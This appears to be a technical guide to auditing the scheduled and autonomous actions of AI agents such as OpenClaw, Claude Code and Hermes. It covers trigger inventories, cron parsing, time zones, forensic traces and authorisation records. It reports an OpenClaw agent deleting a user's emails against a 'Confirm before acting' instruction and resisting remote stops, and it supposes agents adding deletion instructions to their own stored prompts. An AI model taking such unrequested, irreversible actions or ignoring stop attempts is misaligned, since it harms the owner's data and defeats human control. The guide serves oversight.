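# Auditing the scheduled and autonomous actions of AI agents: comparing what was set up with what was run

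## What the audit compares

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Several widely available agents now start work with nobody present, either at a set time, after an outside event, or on a schedule the agent wrote for itself. Auditing those actions means finding out afterwards what someone had set the agent up to do, what it did, and why the two differ, if they do.

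In an invented example, the owner of a mailbox sets an agent to summarise it every weekday at 9:00. At the end of the week, the scheduler's history lists a successful run for every weekday except Thursday, which has no entry. The owner also notices that some messages are missing.

Three records bear on this case, and they are easy to confuse. The job's settings show what the owner configured: five summaries and no deletions. The scheduler's history shows that four runs started and how each ended. The mailbox shows what changed. The settings don't show that Thursday's summary never came. The history contains only times and outcomes, so a run that deleted mail can look the same there as one that didn't. The mailbox alone doesn't show whether the agent, a filter rule or the owner's phone removed the messages.

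Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found much the same separation on disk in version 2026.2.2-3 of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. One file defined the scheduled jobs, another logged each job's runs, and a third kind of file recorded the full conversation, including every command the model issued. They wrote that the central question for an investigator is how the agent's actions compare with what the user "requested, knew, or intended".

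The deletions in the example are realistic. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue as having told the agent "Confirm before acting". She was watching, but her attempts to stop it remotely failed and she had to intervene physically. If a job starts at 9:00 while its owner is on a train, the owner may not discover the loss until days later, and will then have only the records to work from.

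The comparison needs a fixed vocabulary, because the products use different words for the same things.

| Term | Meaning | In the mailbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Job | A stored instruction for an agent, together with the conditions under which it starts | "Summarise the mailbox", weekdays at 9:00 |
| Trigger | Whatever starts a job: a time, an outside event, a web request, a condition check or a person | The clock reaching 9:00 |
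| Payload | What a job gives the agent or computer to carry out, usually a written prompt, sometimes a command or script | The text of the summarising prompt |
| Occurrence | One moment at which a job was due to start under its trigger | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Run | One actual execution of a job | Monday's execution |
| Run history | The scheduler's stored records of runs, with times and outcomes | The four successful entries |
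| Transcript | The stored record of a run's messages and tool calls | Everything the model wrote and requested on Monday |
| Tool call | A request by the model to do something outside itself | A request that the mail service delete a message |
| Effect | A change a run made in the world | A missing message, if a run removed it |

An occurrence can be on the schedule without anything happening, as on Thursday. Similarly, a tool call is only a request, which the mail service may refuse. In the OpenClaw version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the transcript stored each tool call with an identifier and its arguments, then a result with the same identifier, a timestamp and an error flag. This pairing lets an auditor infer a run's probable effect.

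A "scheduled task" in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and an "automation" in OpenClaw are both jobs. Anthropic opens a new "session" for each run of a cloud task. Gruber and Hilgert use "run" more broadly, for any interaction with the agent, including one that a person starts by typing a message. A count of runs in their sense would therefore be too high for this audit.

### Reading a cron expression

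The schedulers in Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent (an agent from the company Nous Research) all accept cron expressions, a notation that comes from cron, the standard Unix scheduler. The job in the example would read:

`0 9 * * 1-5`

The five fields are, from left to right, the minute (0–59), the hour (0–23), the day of the month (1–31), the month (1–12) and the day of the week, where 0 is Sunday. An asterisk means every value, and a hyphen marks a range. So this expression means 09:00 from Monday to Friday, or five occurrences a week. A comma separates the items of a list, and a slash sets a step, so `*/2` in the hour field means every other hour.

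Two rules are easy to misread. The first is that steps restart within their own field, so `*/35` in the minute field starts a job at 0 and 35 minutes past each hour, not every 35 minutes, as Paul Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012), the Linux manual page for the format, explains. The second is that if a schedule restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, the job starts when either one matches. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example `0 9 15 * 1`, which runs at 9:00 on every 15th and every Monday, about five or six times a month. It is easily misread as 9:00 on the 15th only if that is a Monday, which would be at most once a month. An auditor who misreads such a line will report scheduled runs as unexplained.

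The five fields don't specify a time zone or what happens to a run scheduled for a time when the machine is off. Each product has its own rules for both.

### How an agent's job differs from a script

An ordinary cron job runs a set command at a set time. Anyone who reads the script knows the steps in advance, and a log showing that the script finished is fair evidence that they took place. A prompt such as "summarise my mailbox" sets a goal, and the model chooses the steps anew on each run. Microsoft makes this distinction in the documentation for its cloud-monitoring agent, where a scheduled task "isn't a cron job running a script" because the agent plans its approach, queries data sources and reasons about what it finds.

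Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under conditions as fixed as they could make them, and the traces still differed. Asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a checklist file for its heartbeat, a periodic wake-up in which an agent checks for anything that needs attention. They trace the variation to random sampling in the model, differences in the notes and files that the software assembles for it, and outside services that return different results each time. Configuration files and directory layouts stayed the same across their runs. The record of what someone configured is therefore more stable than the transcript, which has to be read separately for each run.

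Even the model can change without anyone editing the job. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* as of early December 2026, if a Hermes Agent job has no model of its own and the installation has no default model for scheduled jobs, the job uses whichever model the owner has selected for chat when it starts. If the owner switches chat models on Wednesday evening, Thursday's job will run on the new model.

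Some jobs on an agent's scheduler don't involve a model. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent with four modes of scheduled task, ranging from a reminder whose time, text and destination someone has written in advance to a full agent run whose content nobody can determine beforehand. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists, as of December 2026, a text event, a message that starts a model's turn, a shell command, and a script that uses the agent's tools. An auditor should check the payload kind early. For a shell command, the command and any script it calls contain all the steps, so the comparison is the same as in ordinary systems work. But the approval prompts and tool restrictions that apply to the OpenClaw agent do not cover command payloads, so a strict policy on the agent does not guarantee that a scheduled command is restricted.

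Agents can also add to the schedule. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes an agent that notices a user repeating a request, offers to turn it into a job, and creates the job once the user confirms a plain-language description of it. The agent then immediately runs the job as a test, which leaves an unscheduled run in the history. OpenClaw limits a job created by an agent to the tools the agent had when it created the job. A running job can also propose the time of its next check, within bounds set by the job's settings. Hermes Agent is stricter by default and does not let scheduled runs create or edit jobs. If the owner lifts that restriction, the jobs that scheduled runs create are stored in the same table as the owner's, with no special ownership, so the table alone may not show whether the owner or an agent came up with a job.

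The audit also covers the account a task runs under. Cron has always run a user's commands under that user's name, but a scheduled task can now reach more. According to Anthropic's documentation as of early December 2026, anything a cloud task does through connected services appears as the owner's action, so commits carry the owner's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the owner's linked account. A new task includes all of the owner's connected services by default, and the agent can write to them as well as read. In the mailbox case, the mail provider's log might well attribute the deletions to the owner, which would be correct as far as the provider can tell.

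Anthropic does not count a stored prompt as live approval for actions during a run, because the start of the run proves only that an authorised session on the account saved the prompt earlier. A separate classifier model normally allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenClaw tells its isolated scheduled runs that no one is present to clarify or approve, although a shell command that needs approval can still hold up a run until somebody answers. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as it stood in autumn 2026, a task pauses if it reaches an action that requires approval. An owner who notices only that no summary arrived may be unable to tell such a pause from a run that finished with nothing to report.

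### Scheduling in the 2026 products

Developers could already use cron to run an agent on a schedule, but during 2026 vendors built schedulers into their products. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), dated 14 April, announced jobs that run on Anthropic's servers and start on a schedule, on a web request or on a GitHub event. Daily caps ranged from 5 to 25 runs, depending on the plan. Anthropic has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks", though the old name still appears in web addresses and parts of the interface. On 17 June, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT a Scheduled page and monitoring tasks, which check the web and connected apps and notify the user only when there is something worth reporting. On 9 July it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer assignments that included scheduled tasks from the start. By autumn, even free accounts could have three active tasks.

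OpenClaw had scheduled jobs and heartbeats by February. OpenClaw's *Automations* now uses that name for the scheduler and keeps `cron` as an alias for the commands. Hermes Agent creates jobs from ordinary sentences, such as a request for a news summary every morning at nine. The feature is therefore available to a very large number of people, though this doesn't show how many use it.

### The four questions

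The audit compares the actions that were due with those that ran, to find any that were missed or that ran without being due. It also checks whether each run followed its instructions and who authorised it.

Thursday's missing summary falls under the first of these. Such gaps are common enough in practice. Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, report that scheduled tasks in their OpenClaw experiments "frequently failed to fire", partly because of bugs that a February release addressed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled OpenClaw agents to visit Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, every 20 minutes for a week. That schedule implies 504 sessions for each agent (three an hour for 168 hours), but the agents completed about 400 each.

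The same study shows why an auditor must also check whether each run matches a scheduled time. The researchers manually restarted sessions that hit server or rate limits, sometimes at a changed frequency, so some of the 400 sessions presumably match no time on the 20-minute schedule. An unexpected run may be a manual start, a test, or a job that nobody has listed yet. Comparing only the totals would miss an extra run if another run was missing, because the two cancel out.

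To check whether a run did what it was told, an auditor needs the transcript and the run's effects. A "succeeded" label in the history of a Claude Code cloud task, for example, indicates how the session ended, not whether the work got done. For the mailbox, the auditor would search the four transcripts for calls that delete messages and compare those calls with the prompt and with the mailbox itself.

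Authorisation is the hardest of the four to recover. One measure in *Auditable Agents* (2026) is the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The auditor can see both actions, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the second attempt. Sometimes the job has no obvious author. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" task that the user never asked for, and OpenAI's help page has an entry on where it came from.

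Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. In the example, the deletions would be directly instructed if the prompt had included "delete newsletters once you have summarised them", and derived from an ambiguous instruction if it had included "keep the inbox tidy". If the prompt mentioned only a summary, the deletions count as initiated by the agent when a transcript shows the model deciding to clear space, and as indeterminate when the transcripts are gone.

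## Listing everything that can start the agent

An audit starts with a list of jobs, because every later comparison depends on it. If a job is missing from the list, its runs will look unexplained, and nobody will notice when it misses a run. OpenClaw and Claude each keep their triggers in several places, and neither has a single command that lists them all.

The auditor should copy the agent's data directory before running anything, since maintenance commands can alter the evidence. OpenClaw's repair tool, Doctor, imports old session files into a database when run with `--fix`. According to OpenClaw, if a bug in version 2026.4.24 has left a duplicate branch in a transcript, Doctor also saves a backup beside the file, then rewrites the original to keep only the active branch. Updating OpenClaw also runs Doctor, so an update during an audit can make the same changes.

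### Where to find each trigger

The table below draws mainly on OpenClaw's *Automation*, an overview from October 2026, and on Anthropic's documentation as of early December.

| What starts the agent | Where its definition is | Which listing omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed job (OpenClaw) | OpenClaw's shared database | The default job list, if the job is disabled |
| Webhook (OpenClaw) | The configuration file | The job list |
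| Condition watcher (OpenClaw) | The job that the condition guards | The run history, when a check finds nothing |
| Heartbeat (OpenClaw) | A text file, the configuration file or an ordinary job, depending on the version | The job list, in versions that rely on the text file |
| Cloud task (Claude) | The owner's Anthropic account | Any search of the owner's disk |
| Desktop task (Claude) | The prompt in a file on the computer, the schedule elsewhere in the app | The task list of a Claude Code session |
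| Session task or loop (Claude) | The Claude Code session | The Desktop app's Scheduled tasks page |
| Operating-system job | The system's own tables, such as each user's crontab | Every list that the agent's software produces |
| Helper agent | The transcript of the run that started it | The job list |

The command `openclaw automations list` shows only enabled jobs. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that adding `--all` includes disabled jobs, which the auditor needs because a job that is off today may have run last week. Archiving a conversation disables every job bound to it, even if nobody meant to stop those jobs, and restoring the conversation does not turn them back on. One-time jobs normally delete themselves after they succeed, so even the full list will not show them. Deleting a conversation leaves its jobs in place, and some may keep running.

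An auditor can also ask the agent to list its jobs, but the tool the agent uses returns a summary that omits payloads and, for event-driven jobs, the trigger. Only a request with administrator rights is sure to cover every job on the installation. OpenClaw quarantines malformed job records so that the valid jobs can keep running, and Doctor reports them. Doctor also warns if it finds a second data directory in the user's default location. It does not check other accounts' home directories, so the auditor has to repeat the search for each account and machine.

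Outside events can start OpenClaw in several ways. A stream job keeps a command running, such as one that follows a log file, and starts the agent when the command prints new lines. It is on the job list but never has a due time, so it is easy to overlook when the list is sorted by next run. According to OpenClaw, the command may still be running after the job's record is deleted. Webhooks, which let another program start the agent with a web request, are not on the job list at all. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *Webhooks* placed them in the `hooks` block of the configuration file, with a shared token that every request had to include. The token shows that the caller knew the secret but does not identify the calling program. A separate mail plugin can also start a run when an email arrives.

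The auditor should also note lifecycle hooks and standing orders, which aren't jobs. Lifecycle hooks are scripts that run on events such as a session reset. Standing orders are permanent instructions in workspace files, and OpenClaw adds them to every session. They don't start a run, but they can change what it does.

A condition watcher is a script attached to a job. The scheduler runs the script first and starts the payload only if it returns `fire: true`. OpenClaw creates no run history for a check that returns `fire: false`, although checks can run every 30 seconds and make up to five tool calls each. The scripts are supposed to be read-only, but one that writes could change something without appearing in the run history, so the auditor should review the script as well as the prompt.

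An auditor needs to know which version of OpenClaw is running before checking heartbeats, because the way they are set up has changed. According to OpenClaw, an older default prompt included an instruction to read a file called `HEARTBEAT.md` and "follow it strictly", so adding a line to that file effectively created a job that no job list would have shown. By October 2026, the heartbeat was a job that the system owned. The December documentation describes a conversion to ordinary jobs, after which the software no longer reads the file. October's version of OpenClaw's *State schema history* marked that conversion as unreleased. If the file differs from the notes already stored for the heartbeat, Doctor may keep both and use the stored notes, so the instructions in `HEARTBEAT.md` may have no effect.

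In May 2026, OpenClaw had an optional trigger called inferred commitments, which created follow-ups from ordinary conversation and delivered them through the heartbeat without an explicit job, according to OpenClaw. Version 2026.8.1 removed the feature, and the database migration discarded the old entries. An auditor who finds an unexplained check-in from May on an upgraded machine may be able to trace it only through the transcript or a backup from before the upgrade.

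Claude's schedulers are separate. The Desktop app's Scheduled tasks page covers cloud and local tasks. For session tasks, the auditor has to open the Claude Code session and ask for the list, as Anthropic describes. A session can hold up to 50 tasks, but recurring ones expire after seven days and one-time ones delete themselves after running, so a late audit may find nothing. If Claude chooses a loop's interval, the list shows only the next wake-up as a one-time task, so the loop can look like a single reminder. A `/loop` command without a prompt uses a built-in prompt or the contents of a `loop.md` file, so the loop's instructions may be elsewhere. In one configuration, Claude Code stores lasting tasks in a project file. If someone copies that file to another folder, sessions there also list the copied tasks but don't run them.

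No agent's own list covers the operating system's scheduler. OpenClaw documents how to run its agent from system cron, so on Linux the auditor should read every user's crontab and the systemd timers. GitHub Actions, which can run Claude Code on a schedule, keeps its definitions in the code repository. OpenClaw's Doctor also warns about old crontab entries that run a script OpenClaw no longer maintains. The script may log the Gateway (OpenClaw's central process) as inactive only because cron couldn't reach the system's service manager, and an auditor could mistake that message for the cause of a missed run.

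Any of these runs can start helper agents, which OpenClaw calls subagents. Gruber and Hilgert found that the call that starts a helper records its prompt and the identifier of its session. The helper's own transcript labels those instructions as coming from a "user", so an auditor who reads only that transcript may think a person asked for the work. The commands for listing this work have changed quickly. In September 2026, OpenClaw still offered `openclaw tasks audit`, which used a ledger of all background work, but by October it had removed the ledger.

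### The forensic map of an early OpenClaw version

Gruber and Hilgert say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant. They read the source code of OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 to see where it might store data. They then carried out a series of actions on a virtual machine running Debian 13, from installing and setting up the agent to having conversations with it.

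After each action, they imaged the disk and compared the image with the previous one. Their software flagged every file or directory that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamp. They filtered out changes from the system's background activity and checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had entered. Since one action separated each pair of images, any remaining change very probably came from that action.

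Almost everything was in `.openclaw`, a hidden directory in the user's home directory. The table pairs the files that matter most for an inventory with their replacements, which OpenClaw's *Database layout* describes as of December 2026.

| Contents | File in version 2026.2.2-3 | Place in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job definitions | `cron/jobs.json` | Shared database, `state/openclaw.sqlite` |
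| Run history | `cron/runs/`, one file per job | `task_runs` table in the shared database |
| Transcripts | `agents/{id}/sessions/`, one file per session | One database per agent |
| Helper agents' runs | `subagents/runs.json` | `subagent_runs` table in the shared database |
| Heartbeat checklist | `workspace/HEARTBEAT.md` | Ordinary jobs, after conversion |

The shared database first appeared in a stable release in version 2026.6.1, and by 2026.6.9 the scheduler used it for jobs and runs. Old files can stay on the disk after the move. Current versions of Doctor leave a remaining `jobs.json` unchanged, and its owner has to install version 2026.9.7 to import it. An auditor who follows the February map on a newer installation may therefore find a plausible list of jobs that no longer controls anything. The database also compresses some transcript entries into a second column. A query that reads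 only the plain-text column will miss them, and OpenClaw advises using its export tools instead.

The most important finding for an inventory is that the same request for a reminder sometimes produced a job in `cron/` and sometimes only an edit to `HEARTBEAT.md`. An auditor who looked only at `jobs.json` would have missed the reminder in the second case. The study shows that both outcomes occur but not how often. In versions that ignore `HEARTBEAT.md`, a reminder can't be triggered from that file, but an agent with shell access could still write a crontab entry. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that a request for a scheduled action produced a job in the scheduler.

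The study covered one operating system and only what was on disk, not memory or network traffic, and it did not test how long the traces last. The researchers sorted the traces into five groups (reasoning, configuration, knowledge, communication and actions) and checked the scheme against published inventories for AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, and the ChatGPT mobile app. Everything in those inventories fitted, but the researchers compared papers and did not examine further systems. They also released a tool that extracts the OpenClaw files automatically.

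### Which settings applied on a past date

The configuration in force is the version of a job's settings that applied at a given moment. As of December 2026, an OpenClaw run finishes under the configuration it started with, and any change made during the run takes effect at the next one. The auditor therefore needs the settings from when the run began, which may differ from the current ones.

A scheduled task's current settings can mislead an auditor about its past runs, as in Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's cloud-monitoring agent. In a copy from May 2026, Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks* presents editing a task in place as better than deleting and recreating it, because the task keeps its execution history. An edit can change the instructions, the schedule, the AI model tier, and whether the agent works in Review or Autonomous mode. If an owner switched a task from Review to Autonomous on 10 May,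 its runs from early May would appear under a task marked Autonomous, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent had been free to act alone during those runs. A recreated task would not have the old runs attached. The task list has a column for who created each task but none for who last changed it.

A change log that keeps the old values solves most of this. IBM's *Monitoring Scheduled Tasks* describes one for a conventional job scheduler. It lists each saved change, separately from the runs, with the time, user, action and previous value. To find the settings that applied to a given run, the auditor starts from today's settings and undoes every change made after that run, newest first. Suppose the owner of the mailbox job changed its prompt on Wednesday evening and its schedule on Friday evening. The auditor would undo both changes to get the settings for Tuesday's run, but only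 Friday's change to get those for Thursday's missing run.

Dated backups are less exact. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, OpenClaw kept earlier copies of its main configuration file, each with the time of its last change. They treat the most recent copy from before an event as the configuration in force at the time. With copies dated 3, 12 and 20 November, for example, they would match a run on 15 November to the copy from 12 November. That match would be wrong if a copy from the 13th or 14th were missing. The backups also covered only the settings for agents, models, channels and permissions. Jobs were stored in a different file, so a backup may show the agent's default model but not the wording of a job's prompt.

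Transcripts can fill some of that gap. When the agent creates a job or edits a file, the tool call contains the new text, and the auditor can replay those calls to rebuild earlier versions. When a person edits the file in a text editor, there is no such call to replay. Claude's local tasks have this problem because the owner can edit the prompt directly in a file called `SKILL.md`, and the next run uses the new text. The file does not contain the schedule or the on/off state, so an old backup of it recovers only part of the configuration.

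Even exact job settings would not show everything the model received. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw did not permanently store the full context of a run. Some log entries listed the tools available to a run but did not name the session, so the researchers had to match them to sessions by time. OpenClaw also deleted log files more than 24 hours old. For most past runs, the auditor can therefore only approximate the configuration in force, and should state which records the approximation is based on.

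### Who created or changed each job

For each job, the auditor should record who created it, who last changed its prompt, whose account it runs under and who approved it. These may be different people, and the agent may have written some or all of the prompt.

A job's recorded creator may not be the person who wrote its current prompt. In OpenClaw, as of December 2026, an administrator can ask the agent in chat to edit any job on the installation, and the edit does not change the recorded creator. The Gateway logs each such request with its method, the run it came from and whether it succeeded. If a prompt has changed since its creator wrote it, an auditor can check that log and the transcript of the administrator's conversation.

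The owner can change too. When someone deletes an owner's account, the job's next run does not start. An administrator can then choose a new owner, who has to accept the job before it runs under their account. The job keeps its identifier through the transfer, so its run history may contain runs under two people's accounts.

Version 2026.8.1 of OpenClaw introduced fuller records of who created each job, but the creators of earlier jobs "remain unknown", according to OpenClaw. Doctor can add a missing account if the stored identity proves whose job it is, but it does not infer ownership from where the job delivers its results. Auditors should be equally careful, because a summary that arrives in someone's chat every morning is weak evidence that the person set it up.

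If an agent created the job, the most useful evidence is the conversation in which it did so. Gruber and Hilgert trace an action back through the transcript to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled trigger or the model's own reasoning. In the mailbox case, the owner might have asked only for a daily summary, and the agent might have added "keep the inbox tidy", the phrase that led to the deletions, when it wrote the stored prompt.

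A job can also change itself. A Claude local task can rewrite its own prompt or schedule with the `update_scheduled_task` tool, but Anthropic says that the owner has to start the run by hand and approve the call each time. The resulting `SKILL.md` looks the same as one the owner typed, but the run's session should show the difference because it contains the call. OpenClaw's scheduled runs can have the narrower power to remove their own job and still finish their reply, so a job missing from the list may have deleted itself without anyone hiding it.

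Who wrote a job and what authority it has to use connected services are separate questions. According to OpenClaw's release notes, a job's connected tools keep only the authority captured when someone created or reauthorised the job, and the scheduler checks that authority against current policy at each run. Rewriting the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily extend what the job can reach. The auditor needs the dates of both the last edit and the last authorisation, because a recently edited job may be running on permissions granted months earlier.

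### Whether a new job should start enabled

When OpenClaw's agent offers to turn a repeated request into a job, the model is following guidance in its prompt, and no separate program detects the repetition. The model is supposed to check the existing jobs first to avoid creating a duplicate. Once the user confirms, the job starts enabled.

OpenClaw saves new jobs as enabled and calls this a deliberate safety choice. If an enabled job fails, it stays on the schedule, records the error and notifies its owner. Nothing supervises a disabled job. If OpenClaw instead saved new jobs as disabled until someone approved them, a job nobody approved would be missing from the default list and would never run or report a problem. OpenClaw considers that worse than a job that runs and visibly fails. The immediate test run also lets the user see real output well before the first scheduled run.

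This is a good argument against dormant drafts, but approval can come before anything is saved. OpenClaw's stream jobs already work this way if the owner has set shell commands to require approval. The Gateway asks the user to approve the specific command and saves no runnable job unless they agree. If the request expires, no draft remains. Approval also leaves better evidence, because the saved result includes an approval identifier, whereas a confirmation in chat is recorded only in the conversation. Chat confirmation depends on the model following its guidance, though OpenClaw's tool policies and approvals still apply to the model's actions.

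Requiring approval before a job is created also has drawbacks. If nobody answers the request, no job is created, but the user may believe that one exists. The approval can also cover less than it seems to. For a stream job, it covers the command being watched, but the prompt triggered by the command's output can later be edited without new approval.

It seems reasonable for a job that only reports to start enabled, since the worst likely result is an unwanted message. The case for requiring approval first is stronger for a job that can delete or send things, because its test run really does those things. If the test fails, OpenClaw removes the job, but that does not restore any mail the run deleted. This case for approval assumes that the user sees the full prompt and the list of tools, not just a one-sentence description.

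### Testing the list for gaps

After building the list from definitions, the auditor should check it against what ran and what changed. Every run in the history should match a job on the list. In OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3, each job's runs were in a file named after the job's identifier, so the auditor could compare the file names with the entries in `jobs.json`. A file with no matching entry indicated that someone had deleted the job or that it had deleted itself. On newer versions, the auditor can compare tables instead, for as long as the history is kept.

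Claude's local tasks also leave files behind when their owner deletes them. The app archives the task's sessions but leaves the folder with its `SKILL.md` file on disk. A folder with no matching task on the Scheduled page therefore probably belongs to a deleted task, and the file still contains that task's last prompt.

Next, the auditor checks the transcripts for activity that has no user request immediately before it, as Gruber and Hilgert suggest. For each such session, the auditor looks for a job, a webhook or a parent agent that could have started it. Sessions that begin with a message labelled "user" still need checking, because a parent agent may have sent that message.

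The last check starts from effects, such as sent messages, commits and deletions, and can reveal triggers that left nothing in the agent's own records. The auditor collects these effects from the services where they happened and looks for the tool call behind each one. In the mailbox case, suppose the provider's log shows deletions at 9:03 on Thursday, but the scheduler's history shows no run at that time. A filter rule or the owner's phone could explain the deletions, but so could a crontab entry or a second installation that uses the same account. The auditor would then look for such entries and installations and add any triggers found to the list.

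Working backwards finds only triggers that have left a trace. It misses jobs that have never run and condition watchers whose conditions have never been met, so the auditor still has to read the trigger definitions, including the disabled ones.

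## Working out which runs were due

An auditor can call a run missing only if it was due. In the mailbox example, this means showing that the job's settings required a summary on Thursday, and at what time. The next task is therefore to turn the list of jobs into a list of the dates and times when each was due to run during the audit period.

For each job, the auditor takes every configuration in force during that period, notes when it began and ended, and works through four steps:

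1. Expand the schedule into dates and times.
2. Apply the schedule's time zone and convert each time to UTC, which has no clock changes.
3. Cross out the occurrences that fell while the job was on hold or after it had expired.
4. Apply the scheduler's own rules for delays, limits and missed work. These give the time when a run should have started, or the reason why none should have.

If the mailbox's owner rescheduled the job on the evening of Friday 6 November, moving it from 9:00 to 8:00, the list has 9:00 for that week and 8:00 from Monday the 9th. Crossed-out rows should stay on the list with a reason beside each, because the auditor may later find that a pause began a day after they thought.

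Schedulers' rules also change. Unless otherwise dated, the rules described here are those the vendors documented as of early December 2026. An auditor checking an older run needs the rules that applied on the date of that run. For example, Claude's cloud tasks launched in April with daily caps, but Anthropic now documents hourly caps.

### Expanding the schedule

Cron runs a job when either the date or the weekday matches, so a job with the schedule `0 9 15 * 1` is due six times in November 2026: on Mondays the 2nd, 9th, 16th, 23rd and 30th, and on Sunday the 15th. If both fields had to match, it would not be due until 15 February 2027. The runs on the 15th and 16th are both due, but can look like a duplicate because they fall on consecutive days.

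OpenClaw and Claude Code's session tasks both follow the either-field rule. In OpenClaw, a plus sign overrides it, so `0 9 15 * +1` runs only when the 15th is a Monday. OpenClaw reads its expressions with Croner, an open-source scheduling library. According to Croner's *Pattern*, a program can set one option to apply this stricter rule to all its expressions. Another option numbers the weekdays from Sunday as 1, so `1-5` means Sunday to Thursday. The auditor therefore needs to know both the expression and how the scheduler reads it. An expression with six fields begins with seconds, so `0 30 9 * * 1` means 9:30 on Mondays.

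The stored schedule is better evidence of which runs were due than the request that led to it. Claude Code, for example, changes a request for a loop every 90 minutes to the nearest interval that fits a simple cron expression, and tells the user which one it chose. In Hermes Agent, a bare `30m` is ambiguous. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes it as a single run after 30 minutes, but the company's user guide describes it as a run every 30 minutes. The job's record has a field for the kind of schedule, which should show whether the job was set to run once or repeatedly.

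In Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for workplaces, a monthly job does not run in months that lack the chosen day, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*. A job set for the 31st is therefore not due in November.

### Applying the time zone

The mailbox job's expression, `0 9 * * 1-5`, gives 21 occurrences in November 2026. Their actual times depend on the product. The table shows them in New York time, which is five hours behind UTC on all 21 days.

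| Where the job runs | Zone that applies | Start in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Claude cloud task | UTC | 4:00 |
| Claude Desktop task on a laptop in New York | The laptop's local time | 9:00 |
| OpenClaw on a host in New York | The host's time zone | 9:00 |
| OpenClaw on a host that uses UTC | The host's time zone | 4:00 |
| OpenClaw on a host that uses Tokyo time | The host's time zone | 19:00 the day before |

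On the Tokyo host, the week's first run starts on Sunday evening New York time, and the last starts on Thursday evening. An auditor working in New York time would find a run on Sunday, when the schedule seems to allow none, and no run on Friday.

Anthropic schedules cloud tasks in UTC unless the cron expression begins with `CRON_TZ=` and the name of a time zone. The preset schedules on the website use local time. An owner in New York who wanted a 9:00 run and wrote `0 13 * * 1-5` in October got it at 9:00 through Friday 30 October and at 8:00 from Monday 2 November, although the settings had not changed.

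A Desktop task follows the computer's clock. If the owner flies to Los Angeles on Wednesday and the laptop switches to local time, Thursday's run is due at noon New York time. For OpenClaw, the auditor needs the time zone the host used on the day the run was due, which may differ from the current one if someone has since moved the installation to another server. For one-time jobs, however, OpenClaw treats a timestamp without a time zone as UTC.

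Hermes Agent lets each job have its own time zone and otherwise uses the one in the owner's profile. Nous Research gives the example of a briefing at 9:00 New York time, which reaches a London user at 14:00 for most of the year but at 13:00 in the autumn week when only Britain has changed its clocks. In 2026, that week's briefings were on 26–30 October.

### When the clocks change

On 1 November 2026, clocks in New York went back from 2:00 to 1:00, so 1:30 came twice, at 05:30 and 06:30 UTC. Suppose an OpenClaw job had the schedule `30 1 * * *` in New York time. Croner treats an expression with a single minute and a single hour as a fixed-time job, so it runs this one once, at the first 1:30. The list of due runs should therefore have one occurrence for that day, at 05:30 UTC.

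On the morning the clocks go back, 1:30 occurs twice, and a job that runs every half hour is due both times. The schedule `30 1,2 * * *` is less clear because it looks like two fixed times. Croner treats any list of hours as an interval, so the job is due three times, at both 1:30s and at 2:30. Vixie cron, the traditional Unix program, treats the same list as fixed times and would start the job only twice.

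The JavaScript library node-cron also runs a 1:30 job once, at the first 1:30, according to its *Timezones and DST*. Red Hat's *How are cron jobs affected when a Daylight Savings change occurs* explains that Linux's system cron likewise starts a fixed-time job only once. But Software AG's *Daylight Savings Time Tips*, written for the Java scheduler Quartz, warns that a job set for 1:05 may run twice.

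The libraries differ more in spring, when the clocks skip an hour. If a job is set for 2:30, node-cron doesn't run it that day. Croner now runs it at 3:00, but its release notes show that version 10 ran it at 3:30. The same release changed how interval jobs behave in the autumn. The auditor should therefore find out which version of the library the scheduler used. The safest way to list the runs due on the night of a clock change is to have that version calculate the times.

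Fixed-interval schedules count elapsed time, regardless of clock changes. If a job runs every 24 hours and last ran at 9:00 on Saturday 31 October, and the clocks go back an hour overnight, it is next due at 8:00 on Sunday. Hermes calculates the next run from the time of the last one, so an interval job's times may also drift with its earlier runs. The auditor can't safely project them from the job's creation date.

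### Pauses, expiries and lost connections

If a scheduler drops runs that come due during a pause, the auditor can cross them out. In Hermes, however, a recurring job that comes due during a pause stays due, and resuming the job normally starts one catch-up run. Suppose the mailbox job ran on Hermes, and its owner paused it on Wednesday evening and resumed it on Thursday at 15:00. Its Thursday run was then due just after 15:00 instead of 9:00. The command `hermes pause`, which stops all scheduled starts at once, also leaves due work to catch up afterwards. A person can still start jobs by hand while it is in effect.

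ChatGPT can pause a task without the owner asking. According to OpenAI, this may happen when a task is inactive or needs some action from the user, or when someone archives or deletes its chat. OpenAI doesn't say how long a task has to be inactive, so the auditor can't calculate when a pause for inactivity began and needs a record of it.

Claude's cloud tasks stop when the owner's subscription is on hold and stay off until the owner turns them back on. Runs therefore become due again only once the owner has done so, even if the subscription resumed earlier.

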